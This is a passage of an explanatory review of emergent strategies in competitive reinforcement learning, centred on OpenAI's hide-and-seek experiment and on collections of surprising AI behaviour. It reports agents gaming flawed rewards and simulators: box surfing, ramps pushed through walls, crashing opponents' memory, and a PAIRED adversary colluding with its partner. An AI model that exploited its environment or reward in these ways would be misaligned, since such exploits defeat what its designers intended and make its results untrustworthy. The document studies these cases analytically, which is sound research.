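Agents could also become too specialised against their opponents. After very long training, their win rates rose and fell as each side adapted to the other, and they did poorly against opponents from separate runs. To counter this, Bansal and colleagues trained three policies together, with each facing current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid from such a group beat the best of three humanoids trained separately by self-play. For ants, the two methods worked about equally well, perhaps because the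 ants behaved much the same in every run.

These results support the claim that opponents can add complexity to a simple world, but the designers also contributed a good deal. A defender that kept the ball out earned an extra 500 points if it had touched the ball and another 500 if it was still standing at the end. It lost 1,000 points for leaving its area. Bansal and colleagues say they kept the two bonuses because the defending looked more realistic with them, so some of the lifelike goalkeeping came directly from the reward. They report no tactic that relied on a fault in MuJoCo. The agents' skill carried over to at least one new situation, since a Sumo humanoid could keep its balance in simulated wind. But other researchers later trained opponents that beat these agents by finding their weaknesses.

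### Teams

Adding teammates makes the reward harder to learn from, because an agent may win through a teammate's play. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues dealt with this in Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams try to take each other's flag and bring it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents received only the game's points and the screen image from their own viewpoint.

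The researchers trained 30 agents at once and matched agents of similar skill. Each agent learned by reinforcement learning from a private reward, which had its own weights for events such as capturing a flag. Meanwhile, a slower process replaced agents that won fewer matches with altered copies of those that won more, including their private rewards. This combination is called *population-based training*. It lets designers list events that might be useful without deciding how much each is worth.

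A team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans on maps that neither side had seen before. Jaderberg and colleagues also let two professional game testers practise against one fixed pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice, the testers won only 25 percent of games. This is some evidence that the agents had no obvious weakness, but two people can try only a small fraction of the possible strategies in twelve hours.

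Part of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and better aim. They responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80 percent of their shots, compared with 48 percent. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often, but still more often than the humans. The agents also used tactics that human players use, such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Every game used a new map, so the agents could not rely on the quirks of a single one.

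Competition alone was not enough here either. An agent rewarded only for the match result, and not for events during the match, learned nothing. Another with a hand-tuned reward improved but levelled off below strong human players. Jaderberg and colleagues also gave their agents a special memory and a network that worked at two speeds, so the final result reflects the whole design and not just the competition.

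*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) applied population-based training to two-a-side football in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The players were spheres with two fixed arms and a box for a head, and they kicked the ball by spinning. A population of 32 agents trained with randomly chosen teammates and opponents. Besides being rewarded for scoring and penalised for conceding, each agent received small rewards for moving towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. As in Capture the Flag, the weights on these rewards evolved according to which agents won.

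At first all the players chased the ball. Later they spread out, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as interceptions over the same distance. To test passing, Liu and colleagues placed two opponents in front of the player with the ball and a teammate to one side. After 5 billion steps of training, the player completed no passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 in 100 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 and 56. Training never rewarded passing, and the weight on the reward for chasing the ball had fallen early on.

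Training produced real cooperation, but the success of the strongest teams' strategies depended on the opponent. Liu and colleagues ran a million matches between ten trained teams and found a cycle among three of them. Team A won or drew 59.7 percent of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1 percent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 percent against A. Yet Elo ratings put B first and A fifth, and predicted that B would beat A 62 percent of the time.

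The designers had also switched off physical contact between players, which made fouls impossible and avoided the need for complicated rules about them. This must have removed any tactic that exploited faults in how the bodies collide. Players with more realistic bodies needed more help to learn. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) describes players that acquired basic and intermediate skills in two stages before they learned the full game against a population of opponents, again with extra rewards to guide them.

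### Programs in Core War

The competitors in Core War, a 1984 game, are short programs called warriors. They share one circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and a virtual computer executes their instructions in turn. Because the computer does not distinguish code from data, a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions. It wins by making the opponent execute an instruction that ends the opponent's process. Some warriors "bomb" the memory with such instructions, some copy themselves to many places, and some scan for the opponent before attacking. Players have long known that these strategies can beat one another in cycles.

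In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve warriors. The title refers to the hypothesis in biology that organisms must keep evolving just to keep up with others that are also evolving. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, received a short manual for the game's programming language and wrote new warriors or modified existing ones. It did not learn during the experiment. The warriors improved through selection, which kept the best one found for each combination of two traits, the number of parallel processes it started and the amount of memory it used. When the researchers stopped preserving variety in this way, the search produced weaker warriors.

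In the first experiment, each run evolved warriors against a single fixed opponent, one of 294 warriors written by people. On average, a warrior that the language model wrote without any evolution beat 1.7 percent of the human-written warriors. After evolution, 96.3 percent of the human-written warriors lost or drew against at least one of the evolved ones. Each evolved warrior was specialized, though, and could beat or draw with only 27.9 percent of the human-written warriors on average.

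In the second experiment, each round added an opponent. The first round of each run evolved a warrior to beat one human warrior, the next evolved another to beat both of those, and so on. Kumar and colleagues made 96 such runs and tested the evolved warriors against 317 human warriors. Over the rounds, the evolved warriors beat or drew with a growing share of the human ones. One of the better evolved warriors beat 80 percent of them. The best warriors tended to start many parallel processes, which makes sense because an opponent has to stop every process to win.

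Warriors grew stronger even when each new one faced only the previous round's champion. Facing more past champions mainly reduced cycling, and the number of rock-paper-scissors triplets fell by 77 percent with ten champions instead of one. In Balduzzi and colleagues' terms, the warriors improved in the transitive part of the game. The cyclic part remained, but the search circled less within it when warriors faced more past champions.

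Separate runs also became more alike in which human-written warriors they could beat, although their code stayed as different as before. Kumar and colleagues see this as pressure towards one general-purpose way of playing, and compare it to the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The pressure was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. On the trend they fitted, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

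The comparison does not separate the effect of more varied opponents from the effect of more search. Each round began with the champions of earlier rounds, so later warriors had faced more varied opponents and had also been through more search, while the runs against a fixed opponent lasted only one round. Earlier champions also never changed once added, so this process is simpler than an arms race in which both sides keep learning.

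Still, experiments with both bodies and programs largely show that a wider or longer-lasting set of opponents makes agents stronger in general, though it does not remove every cycle or weakness.

Programs written by the language model also exploited edge cases in Kumar and colleagues' version of Core War, such as runaway growth that produced extremely large integers, so the researchers had to add protective code around it. They don't say whether any warrior won a battle this way. Core War has exact rules and no physics to approximate, which shows that an environment can contain exploitable faults even when its rules are exact.

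## The hide-and-seek experiment

The wrestlers and footballers had little besides their own bodies and, in some games, a ball. Baker and colleagues gave their hide-and-seek agents boxes and ramps, which the agents used in almost everything they learned, including the exploits.

### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. Each episode has randomly placed walls and rooms, two ramps, and three to nine boxes, at least three of them elongated. The hiders have to stay out of the seekers' sight, and the seekers have to keep a hider in view.

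An episode lasts 240 time steps. During the first 40 percent, or 96 steps, the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. This *preparation phase* gives the hiders time to run off or rearrange the objects. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any hider, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside a square 18 metres wide gets −10. Agents get no reward for moving a box or climbing a ramp.

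Each agent is a sphere that can push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab objects and lock them in place. Grabbing ties the agent to the nearest object within reach in front of it until the agent lets go. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The agent's policy receives the positions and speeds only of things in clear view within a 135-degree cone, along with readings from 30 distance sensors arranged in a circle around the agent.

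A hider that builds a shelter has to wait for its reward, sometimes for 100 steps or more. Baker and colleagues therefore used a discount factor of 0.998, so that a reward 240 steps away still counts for 62 percent of its value. With the wrestlers' factor of 0.995, it would count for only 30 percent. At the first step of an episode, the prospect of staying hidden for all 144 scored steps is worth

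$$\sum_{t=96}^{239} 0.998^{t} \approx 103$$

points to a hider, and the prospect of being in view throughout is worth −103. Good preparation can therefore make a difference of about 200 points.

Every agent in the arena uses the same network, which receives the agent's role as part of its input. This is self-play in the strictest sense, since one network plays both hiders and seekers. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network instead, the agents went through the same stages but needed more episodes.

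### Six stages

| Stage | Who adapted | What they learned | Total episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both teams | Hiders flee and seekers pursue | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders | Move boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million |
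| Box surfing | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp, get onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building the fort | About 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts box surfing slightly later than Baker and colleagues do, at almost 390 million episodes. The other figures are approximate and come from Baker and colleagues. Their standard set-up took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. At that pace, all six stages would take nearly five days.

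The stages took very different amounts of training. The seekers needed another 75 million episodes to learn to get past the forts, probably because a ramp is useless until a seeker has dragged it to the right place, climbed it and dropped over the wall. The hiders learned to counter the ramps after only 10 million more. They could already drag and lock boxes, so they had most of the skills they needed.

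Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage, because it seemed to leave the seekers without a tool. But seekers can still climb a locked ramp. In one episode that the researchers traced step by step, a lone hider locked both ramps and shut itself in a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. The seeker dragged a square box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp and jumped onto the box. It then rode the box to the edge of the fort and jumped in. The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so this worked only because the hider had left the ramps within reach.

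The hiders responded by locking every box as well, which takes time. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes during the preparation phase than single hiders, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. This is evidence of some division of labour, though three hiders locked far fewer than three times as many boxes as one, perhaps partly because they sometimes ran out of boxes. The World Economic Forum (2019) describes a similar division in the earlier ramp defence, when two hiders often lacked the time to go for the ramps together, so one prepared the fort while the other dealt with the ramps.

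Baker and colleagues tracked these changes by recording how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Fort building was easy to see in these measurements because the hiders began to move and lock many more boxes during the preparation phase. Box surfing, the strategy that surprised the researchers most, increased box movement only slightly during the main phase, so anyone relying on the measurements alone could easily have missed it.

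The training curves average three independent runs, so the sequence of stages does not depend on one lucky run. Baker and colleagues write that the range of strategies in this world is limited and that the agents will probably not get beyond the six stages.

### What the stages depended on

The agents learned through Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm that also trained the wrestlers. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in the work. Baker and colleagues would probably agree, since they present their result as an example of what standard algorithms can do at large scale.

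#### The amount of play behind each adjustment

The *batch size* is the amount of play that the algorithm averages over before it adjusts the network. Baker and colleagues counted it in ten-step pieces and normally used 64,000 pieces, or 640,000 steps. With 32,000 pieces, the agents still reached ramp defence after a similar number of episodes, although training took more hours. With 16,000 or 8,000 pieces, they did not reach it within the number of episodes allotted to each run, according to OpenAI, so a longer run might have succeeded.

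Baker and colleagues do not explain why small batches failed, but one plausible reason is that useful accidents are rare. If a seeker gets over a wall once in thousands of episodes, a batch of a few hundred will usually contain no example, and the adjustment based on it will be mostly noise. A large batch averages out more of the noise, so a weak but consistent advantage has a better chance of changing the policy.

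#### A critic that can see through walls

The algorithm compares the result of each action with the average result, which comes from a *critic*, a second network that predicts how much more reward the agent will receive. In hide-and-seek, the critic receives the state of the entire arena, including everything that walls and boxes hide from the agent. The policy acts only on what the agent can see, so the critic is no longer needed after training.

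Baker and colleagues also trained agents whose critic had the same restricted view as the agent. With the same amount of computing, those agents never progressed beyond ramp use. This makes sense because a seeker outside a fort can't see what the hiders are doing inside, so a critic with the same view would lack much of the information needed to distinguish a good move from luck.

The claim that competition and a simple reward produced the six stages is incomplete, because training also needed this extra information. The full-view critic contains no hints about forts or ramps, but it gives the learning process information that neither team has during play. A robot maker could supply that information in a simulator, where the software tracks the position of everything, but doing so in a real building would be hard.

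#### Variety, or somewhere to hide

Baker and colleagues also varied how much the world changed from one episode to the next, while keeping the batch size constant.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
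| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2* |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2* |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

\* The hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields.

The researchers conclude that randomisation helps new strategies to emerge, even though it gives the agents a wider range of situations to learn. The results support a narrower conclusion, because the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of having a wall to build against. With random walls in place, the agents reached all six stages even when every match was one against one and the seven boxes always had the same shapes. Removing the walls caused most of the drop in progress, but it takes away building material as well as variety. A hider can make a fort from two boxes and an interior wall, but on an open floor a lone hider has to surround itself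 with boxes before the seeker starts to move.

Randomisation did not prevent box surfing, which appeared even in the most varied worlds because the force that makes it possible is the same in all of them. It was absent from the least varied worlds only because the seekers there never learned to use ramps, so the variety that helped the agents develop also helped them reach the exploit.

Training took far longer when the researchers changed the minimum number of elongated boxes, or when each agent had its own lock that teammates could not undo. Compared with a simpler design, the network's *attention* mechanism, which relates the objects in view to one another, reduced the number of episodes needed but slightly increased the hours of computing. Once trained, the agents could handle somewhat larger games than they had practised, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually with four to six hiders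 or with three or four ramps.

The rules about locking also affected which defence emerged. Baker and colleagues built a simpler arena with one ramp and a single corner room containing two boxes. Agents could lock the boxes but not the ramp. At first the hiders blocked the doors with the boxes, and the seekers responded by using the ramp to get over the wall. The hiders couldn't lock the ramp, so they began pulling it into the room before blocking the doors. In one traced episode, one hider fetched the ramp while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate. In one respect this defence is better than the one in the main game, because it leaves the seekers with no ramp to climb.

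### Faster simulators and smaller experiments

Baker and colleagues published the code for their environment, but the experiment is hard to repeat because it requires so much play. At 240 steps per episode, the six stages come to about 110 billion steps. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the game on Madrona, an engine that runs many copies of a world at once on a graphics processor. They reached more than 1.9 million steps per second on a single processor, fast enough to simulate 110 billion steps in about 16 hours. Training the networks would take additional time. Their result concerns simulation speed and is not in itself evidence that the same six stages would recur. Their version also replaces MuJoCo with different physics code, so strategies that depend on how MuJoCo handles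 contacts might not work in it, though strategies that depend on how the agents move should.

Some experiments with similar games have been much smaller. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) trained agents to play from images in the Unity game engine for 8 million steps. That is about as many steps as 33,000 episodes of Baker and colleagues' game, in which the hiders needed 25 million episodes to learn to build forts.

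In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) built a flat world in which agents collect healing items, hit one another and try to stay inside a shrinking safe zone. He trained agents in eight versions of the game, for 10 million steps each. They learned to stay in the zone and use the healing items, though not reliably in some versions. Beyond that, he found only two emergent behaviours. In two versions, each with a pair of opponents, the agents stopped attacking each other, and in most of the others they spread out to avoid being killed.

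Both behaviours avoided a fight, and the reward probably explains the first. In the two versions with peaceful agents, an agent earned a point for every step it was alive, and the match ended when only one agent remained. Killing the opponent therefore stopped the killer from earning more points. The wrestlers that kept their starting reward had a similar incentive. In three of Fanti's four team versions, the agents' rewards rose until about 4 million steps and then fell.

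Fanti's agents differed from Baker and colleagues' in several other ways. Each adjustment used 512 steps of play, compared with 640,000 in the earlier work. He also gave the critic only the agent's own view, because early trials suggested that agents with an all-seeing critic searched slightly less for items. He acknowledges that his training was much shorter and suggests that future work train fewer versions for more steps. Because the experiments differ in so many ways, his results don't count against the hide-and-seek findings, but they show that competition doesn't produce an arms race when peace earns agents more reward.

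### Box surfing

A person standing on a box can't make it slide across the floor by walking on it. Suppose a walker of mass $m_a$ stands on a box of mass $m_b$ and pushes backwards with its feet so as to move forward with a force $F$. By Newton's third law, the feet push the box backwards with the same force. Ignoring friction with the floor, the accelerations $a_a$ of the walker and $a_b$ of the box satisfy

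$$m_a a_a + m_b a_b = F - F = 0.$$

The net force on the pair is zero. If the walker also holds on to the box so that the two have to move together, neither moves.

The hide-and-seek agents have no feet. Their movement action applies a force directly to the agent's body, and nothing receives an equal push in the opposite direction. When an agent stands on a box and grabs it, the same force has to move both of them, and they accelerate together at

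$$a = \frac{F}{m_a + m_b}.$$

If the box weighs as much as the agent, the agent accelerates half as fast as it would alone. Friction between the box and the floor makes the ride slower. With a friction coefficient $\mu$ and gravity $g$, the acceleration is

$$a = \frac{F}{m_a+m_b} - \mu g,$$

and the box starts to slide only if the force is greater than $\mu (m_a+m_b)g$. The agent behaves like a person on a skateboard with a powerful fan strapped to their back. The fan pushes against the air, while the agent's force pushes against nothing at all.

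In MuJoCo's equation of motion, $\tau$ holds the forces from motors and $f$ the forces from contacts. A real walker's motors bend its legs, but the ground pushing back on its feet drives it forward, so its forward force belongs in $f$ and disappears when its feet leave the ground. The hide-and-seek agents' movement force is part of $\tau$ and acts even in mid-air, without an opposite push on whatever the agent is standing on. This is a sensible shortcut for spheres that were supposed to stay on the floor, because the floor is far too heavy for the missing push to move. The shortcut makes a visible difference only when the agent stands on something light enough to slide.

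Published accounts differ on what made surfing possible. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, say that the seekers exploited a bug in the physics simulator. Baker and colleagues attribute surfing to the movement action, which works whether or not the agent is on the ground. OpenAI's description, which Dharna and colleagues quote, gives the same explanation. Baker and colleagues' explanation is more accurate, because the simulator, MuJoCo, correctly computed the motion of a body with a force applied to it. The agents obeyed the simulated laws of physics exactly, though those laws differ from the real ones, so *The Sociable*, an online magazine, was wrong to report at the time that they were "even breaking the simulated laws of physics".

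Correcting MuJoCo would not have prevented surfing, because the fault lay in how the designers had applied the movement force. They could have switched that force off whenever an agent was not touching the floor, or applied an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent stood on. Baker and colleagues instead kept surfing in the game and reported it as the fifth stage. The hiders found their own defence, which was possible because the rules already let them lock objects in place.

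### Running away forever

In the earliest versions of the game, the floor had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it, away from the seekers, for the rest of the episode. Baker and colleagues mention hiders that left the arena while shielding themselves with boxes, so the "wall" was presumably one of the elongated boxes. The seekers started 96 steps late and would have had to catch up with the hiders and get round the box to see them, so the hiders always won.

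A real hider could do the same in an open field with a large enough board, so this strategy did not need unrealistic physics. People who play hide-and-seek agree on a boundary, often without saying so, but the designers hadn't put one into the world. The researchers added walls to limit the space and a penalty for going too far outside it. The penalty is ten times what a hider earns in a successful step, which makes running away a poor choice even for a hider that gets past the walls. Because the fix changed both the world and the reward, Dharna and colleagues say the case could also have gone into their chapter on flawed objectives.

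After the researchers added the boundary, hiders still used a milder form of the same tactic, which was no longer unbeatable. In some of the one-against-one matches on an open floor, they never learned to build forts and instead ran around carrying boxes as shields. This is a legitimate way to play hide-and-seek, and the researchers describe it only as less sophisticated.

### Ramps pushed out through walls

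Hiders also learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the arena at just the right angle until it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. OpenAI, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, says the hiders "abuse the contact physics of MuJoCo".

OpenAI does not explain in detail how the ramps got through, but MuJoCo's soft contacts, which let bodies overlap slightly, suggest a likely mechanism. An agent that keeps pushing a ramp into a corner forces it a little way into the walls. A simulator normally separates overlapping bodies by the shortest route. Once the ramp is far enough into a wall, that route may lead out the far side, and the contact force then helps push the ramp out instead of keeping it in. In a corner, two walls push the ramp in different directions, which may be why the angle mattered.

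A real ramp would have stayed in the arena, so this environment exploit depends on the simulator's physics and not just on how the designers set up the game. The simulator let ramps pass through walls, although Quanta Magazine reported that it ruled out impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, which may be true of agents.

Moving a ramp outside the wall helps the hiders more than locking it, because seekers can still use a locked ramp to get onto a box. Without a ramp, the seekers can neither climb into a fort nor surf. If the hiders remove both ramps during the preparation phase, the seekers can't stop them, and none of the strategies in the six stages would counter it. This makes the trick much closer than surfing to a glitch without a counter.

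The researchers don't say how they dealt with this exploit in the main game. In the smaller arena with a single room, agents lose reward if they take an object outside. A similar rule would discourage the trick without changing the physics, but ramps could still pass through the wall, and an agent might push one through if the gain from hiding outweighed the penalty.

It is also unclear how common the exploit was. Baker and colleagues document box surfing with training curves from three runs, but they cover running away and the exploitation of inaccurate physics in a single sentence, without saying how many runs produced either behaviour or when in training it appeared. These cases show that such exploits can happen, but not how often. Baker and colleagues call methods for generating environments without these unwanted behaviours an important direction for future research.

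### Games with food

Baker and colleagues also changed the goal of the game to test whether competition would lead to tool use under other rules. In the first version, they added five pieces of food in the middle of the arena. The hiders could eat only when every hider was out of sight, so they learned to build their fort around the food. The agents went through the first four stages of the original game, and the amount of food eaten rose and fell with the quality of the forts. It fell while the seekers were learning to chase, rose once the hiders could build, levelled off when the seekers began to use ramps, and rose again as the hiders learned to defend against the ramps.

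In the second version, each piece of food disappeared when a hider ate it, and a new one appeared somewhere else in a central square. The hiders now needed a fort that enclosed the whole square. They learned to build one after 15 billion samples of play when the square was one sixth as wide as the arena, and after 45 billion when it was one fifth as wide. When it was a quarter as wide, they gave up on the food and settled for the simpler strategy of building a small fort to protect themselves.

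A third version, the food-protection game, produced the surprising result. Being seen no longer matters in this version. Two seekers try to collect 50 pieces of food, and three hiders try to stop them using seven elongated boxes. Each piece collected gives each seeker 3 points and takes 3 from each hider. An episode lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move in the first 100, and only the seekers can move in the last 60, so whatever the hiders build has to protect the food without their help. The food lies in a central square two thirds as wide as the arena, and the researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of it as possible.

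After about 70 billion samples, the hiders had learned to trap the seekers instead. During the preparation phase, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner. The third followed at a distance and, when the others had finished, quickly closed off the corner with a box without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders also used two boxes to make the trap more secure. Baker and colleagues write that this behaviour completely surprised them.

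The trap is much easier to build than the fort they had in mind. The arena's walls form two of the trap's sides, and it only has to hold two seekers, while a fort around the food would need boxes on all four sides of a very large square. The trap doesn't depend on faulty physics, so it would work equally well in a faithful copy of the real world. The seekers can't act during the preparation phase, but another agent can still push them, just as a person could push a robot that is switched off.

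The reward had no obvious flaw either. It rewarded the hiders for protecting the food, and they protected it. They did not build the large, complex structures the researchers had hoped to see, but the rules never required them to. To prevent the trap, the designers would have had to hold the seekers in place during the preparation phase, and they would have known to do so only if they had already thought of the strategy. More accurate physics would therefore remove some of the surprises in hide-and-seek, such as the vanishing ramps, but it would not remove this trap.

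Baker and colleagues tried different versions of a penalty for hiders that went close to the wall. In the main version, the penalty applied only after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the trap appeared after 35 billion samples, half as many as in the main version, and one hider stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the hiders lost points for going into the corner, so they learned to stay near the middle and use an elongated box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance. This took 140 billion samples, twice as many as in the main version.

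## Case reports of exploits in simulators and in deployed systems

Researchers who discover an exploit usually fix the simulator, repeat the experiment and publish only the second result. Baker and colleagues gave the vanishing ramps one sentence, and many other exploits are never published. People know about these mostly from stories that researchers tell one another, some of which have been recorded in three collections.

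### How the collections came about

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who use evolutionary search. The researchers chose them from 90 submissions, received after a call to the field's mailing lists, and describe the collection as "greatest hits". The contributors of the published stories became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand.

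Krakovna and colleagues drew on a narrower list that covers only specification gaming. It combines several older lists with new examples from other researchers, and it had about 60 entries by April 2020.

Dharna and colleagues extended the idea to the whole of machine learning. Of their 26 anecdotes, 16 are new and the other ten come from interviews, papers and posts that were already public. In their call, they asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and they also wrote directly to researchers they thought had a good story.

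The collections overlap, so adding up their totals would count some cases more than once. For example, the boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners appears in more than one collection. Lehman and Clune worked on both the first and the last, and Krakovna is also a co-author of the last.

A collection like this can prove that a kind of exploit happens and show how many forms exploits take, but it can't show how often they happen, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd occurred. Ninety submissions could come from a field where one experiment in two produces an exploit, or one in a thousand. The direction of the error is also unclear. The editors chose striking stories, which makes exploits look more dramatic than they usually are, but Lehman and colleagues also explain why many cases go unreported. Surprise seems too subjective for a scientific paper, the exploit often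 has nothing to do with the research question, and reviewers expect authors to report the final experiment as if it were the only one. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners to measure how common surprises are, though the results would still depend on what people chose to report.

### The player that crashed its opponents

In 1997, a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament for programs that play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board. Most students submitted programs that search through possible moves. One entry was a neural network produced by evolutionary search. Lehman and colleagues report that it won many of its games by playing its first move extremely far away.

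The network could choose such distant moves because it expressed them through output units that used an exponential function, which turns small changes in input into huge changes in output. With an input of 5, such a unit gives about 148, and with an input of 10 it gives about 22,026. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include each new move. A program that stores every square of a board 22,026 squares wide and equally high needs room for about 485 million squares. At one byte per square, that is far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. These numbers are only an illustration, but the opponents did run out of memory, crash and forfeit the match.

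The move was legal, since the board had no edge, and the reward was for winning. The flaw was in the opponents' programs, which crashed in response to the distant stone. A human opponent would have ignored it and carried on. A programmer could easily have prevented the crash by storing only the occupied squares, but an opponent could not have learned to do this, so it had no way to counter the move within the tournament.

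### Signals and parasites

Rivals can also exploit each other without any programming error. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, small two-wheeled robots looked for food and avoided poison. The food and poison were both red lights that the robots could tell apart only up close. Each robot also had a blue light. When conditions favoured cooperation, the robots evolved to light up at the food, which helped others find it. But in some cases where robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to show blue at the poison. In other experiments, the researchers expected competing robots to leave their lights off, but some lit up anyway, then drove behind the food, where the others couldn't see the light.

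The biologist Thomas Ray's *Tierra*, from 1990, is a more complicated case, a population of short programs that copy themselves inside a virtual computer. The system makes random copying errors and deletes the oldest and most faulty programs. It has no score, so a program succeeds only by leaving copies. Ray expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but competing strategies appeared the first time the system ran without crashing.

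The programs could run their neighbours' code. Some, called parasites, lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbour's instead, which made them shorter and faster to copy. Other programs then became immune by changing the patterns that parasites used to find the copying code, and parasites evolved ways round the immunity. "Hyper-parasites" took over a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. Each trick had a counter, so it added to the variety in the population, as the glitch G did in rock-paper-scissors once L was available.

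### The adversary that recognised its partner

PAIRED, a training method from 2020, has three learners. An adversary designs levels, and two agents, called the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The aim is to give the protagonist levels that it can't yet solve but could learn to solve. Ideally, the adversary would look for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the protagonist's score. Researchers rarely have a perfect player to compare with, so PAIRED uses the antagonist in its place:

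$$\text{regret} \approx R_{\text{antagonist}} - R_{\text{protagonist}}$$

Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for widening the gap between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's, and rewards the protagonist for narrowing it. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100. Both agents score 0 on an impossible level and 100 on a trivial one, so the adversary earns nothing from either. If the antagonist scores 80 on a harder level and the protagonist scores 30, the adversary earns 50. It should therefore look for levels that are difficult but possible.

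Dharna and colleagues report that training failed when the inventors of PAIRED tried it on a robotics task. The adversary disturbed the robot during the episode by changing the resistance of a joint, instead of designing a level in advance. Training failed because the adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. On the scale above, this could bring the gap close to 100, the most the adversary can earn, while teaching the protagonist almost nothing.

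The researchers never fully established how the adversary recognised its partner. The two agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position and speed revealed which one was in control. The antagonist may even have learned to return to positions that the adversary could recognise. To test this explanation, researchers could make the adversary choose its forces before the episode and apply the same ones to both agents. If the explanation is right, the favouritism should disappear.

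The adversary and the antagonist had shared a goal from the start, although Dharna and colleagues call their behavior collusion. The mistake was in the measure of regret, which makes sense only if the two agents being compared face the same task, so a perfect physics simulator would not have helped. Both agents face the same task when the level is fixed in advance, but an adversary that acts during the episode can give each agent a different task. The inventors published the method in 2020, but the details of the collusion first appeared in Dharna and colleagues' collection six years later. Those details are based on what the researchers saw, without published measurements of the forces.

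### Exploits without a rival

Agents also find exploits when they have no opponent. Lehman and colleagues describe the single-agent case most like the vanishing ramps, in which researchers evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground between one step and the next. The simulator then pushed those cells out with a force that no real ground would supply, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. The researchers had to increase the damping, set a minimum body size and change the rule for the time step.

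An agent can also exploit a simulator that is itself a neural network. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what would happen next in the video game Doom, then trained a small controller entirely inside those predictions. The player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting in some episodes and made fireballs disappear as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that such a policy will usually fail in the real game, because it leads to situations where the predictions are wrong. They had also given the controller access to the network's internal memory, which made the network easier to manipulate. A programmer can correct a faulty line in an ordinary simulator, but a learned simulator may be wrong almost anywhere its training data did not cover.

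The walker that doesn't use its feet is harder to classify. Simulated humanoids usually train under a rule that ends the episode when the torso drops too low. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule and used an algorithm that looks for as many different ways of moving as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. They assumed that the humanoid couldn't move without its feet ever touching the ground. But it fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air, so its feet hardly touched the ground.

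Dharna and colleagues place this among exploits of the environment and attribute it to bugs in the physics code, but they don't identify one. A real robot might well be able to shuffle along on its hips. Lehman and colleagues report an almost identical case, in which a six-legged robot flipped over and walked on its elbows, but they list it as a valid solution that exceeded expectations. The two collections classify the same kind of behaviour differently, which is another reason not to read much into the number of cases in each category.

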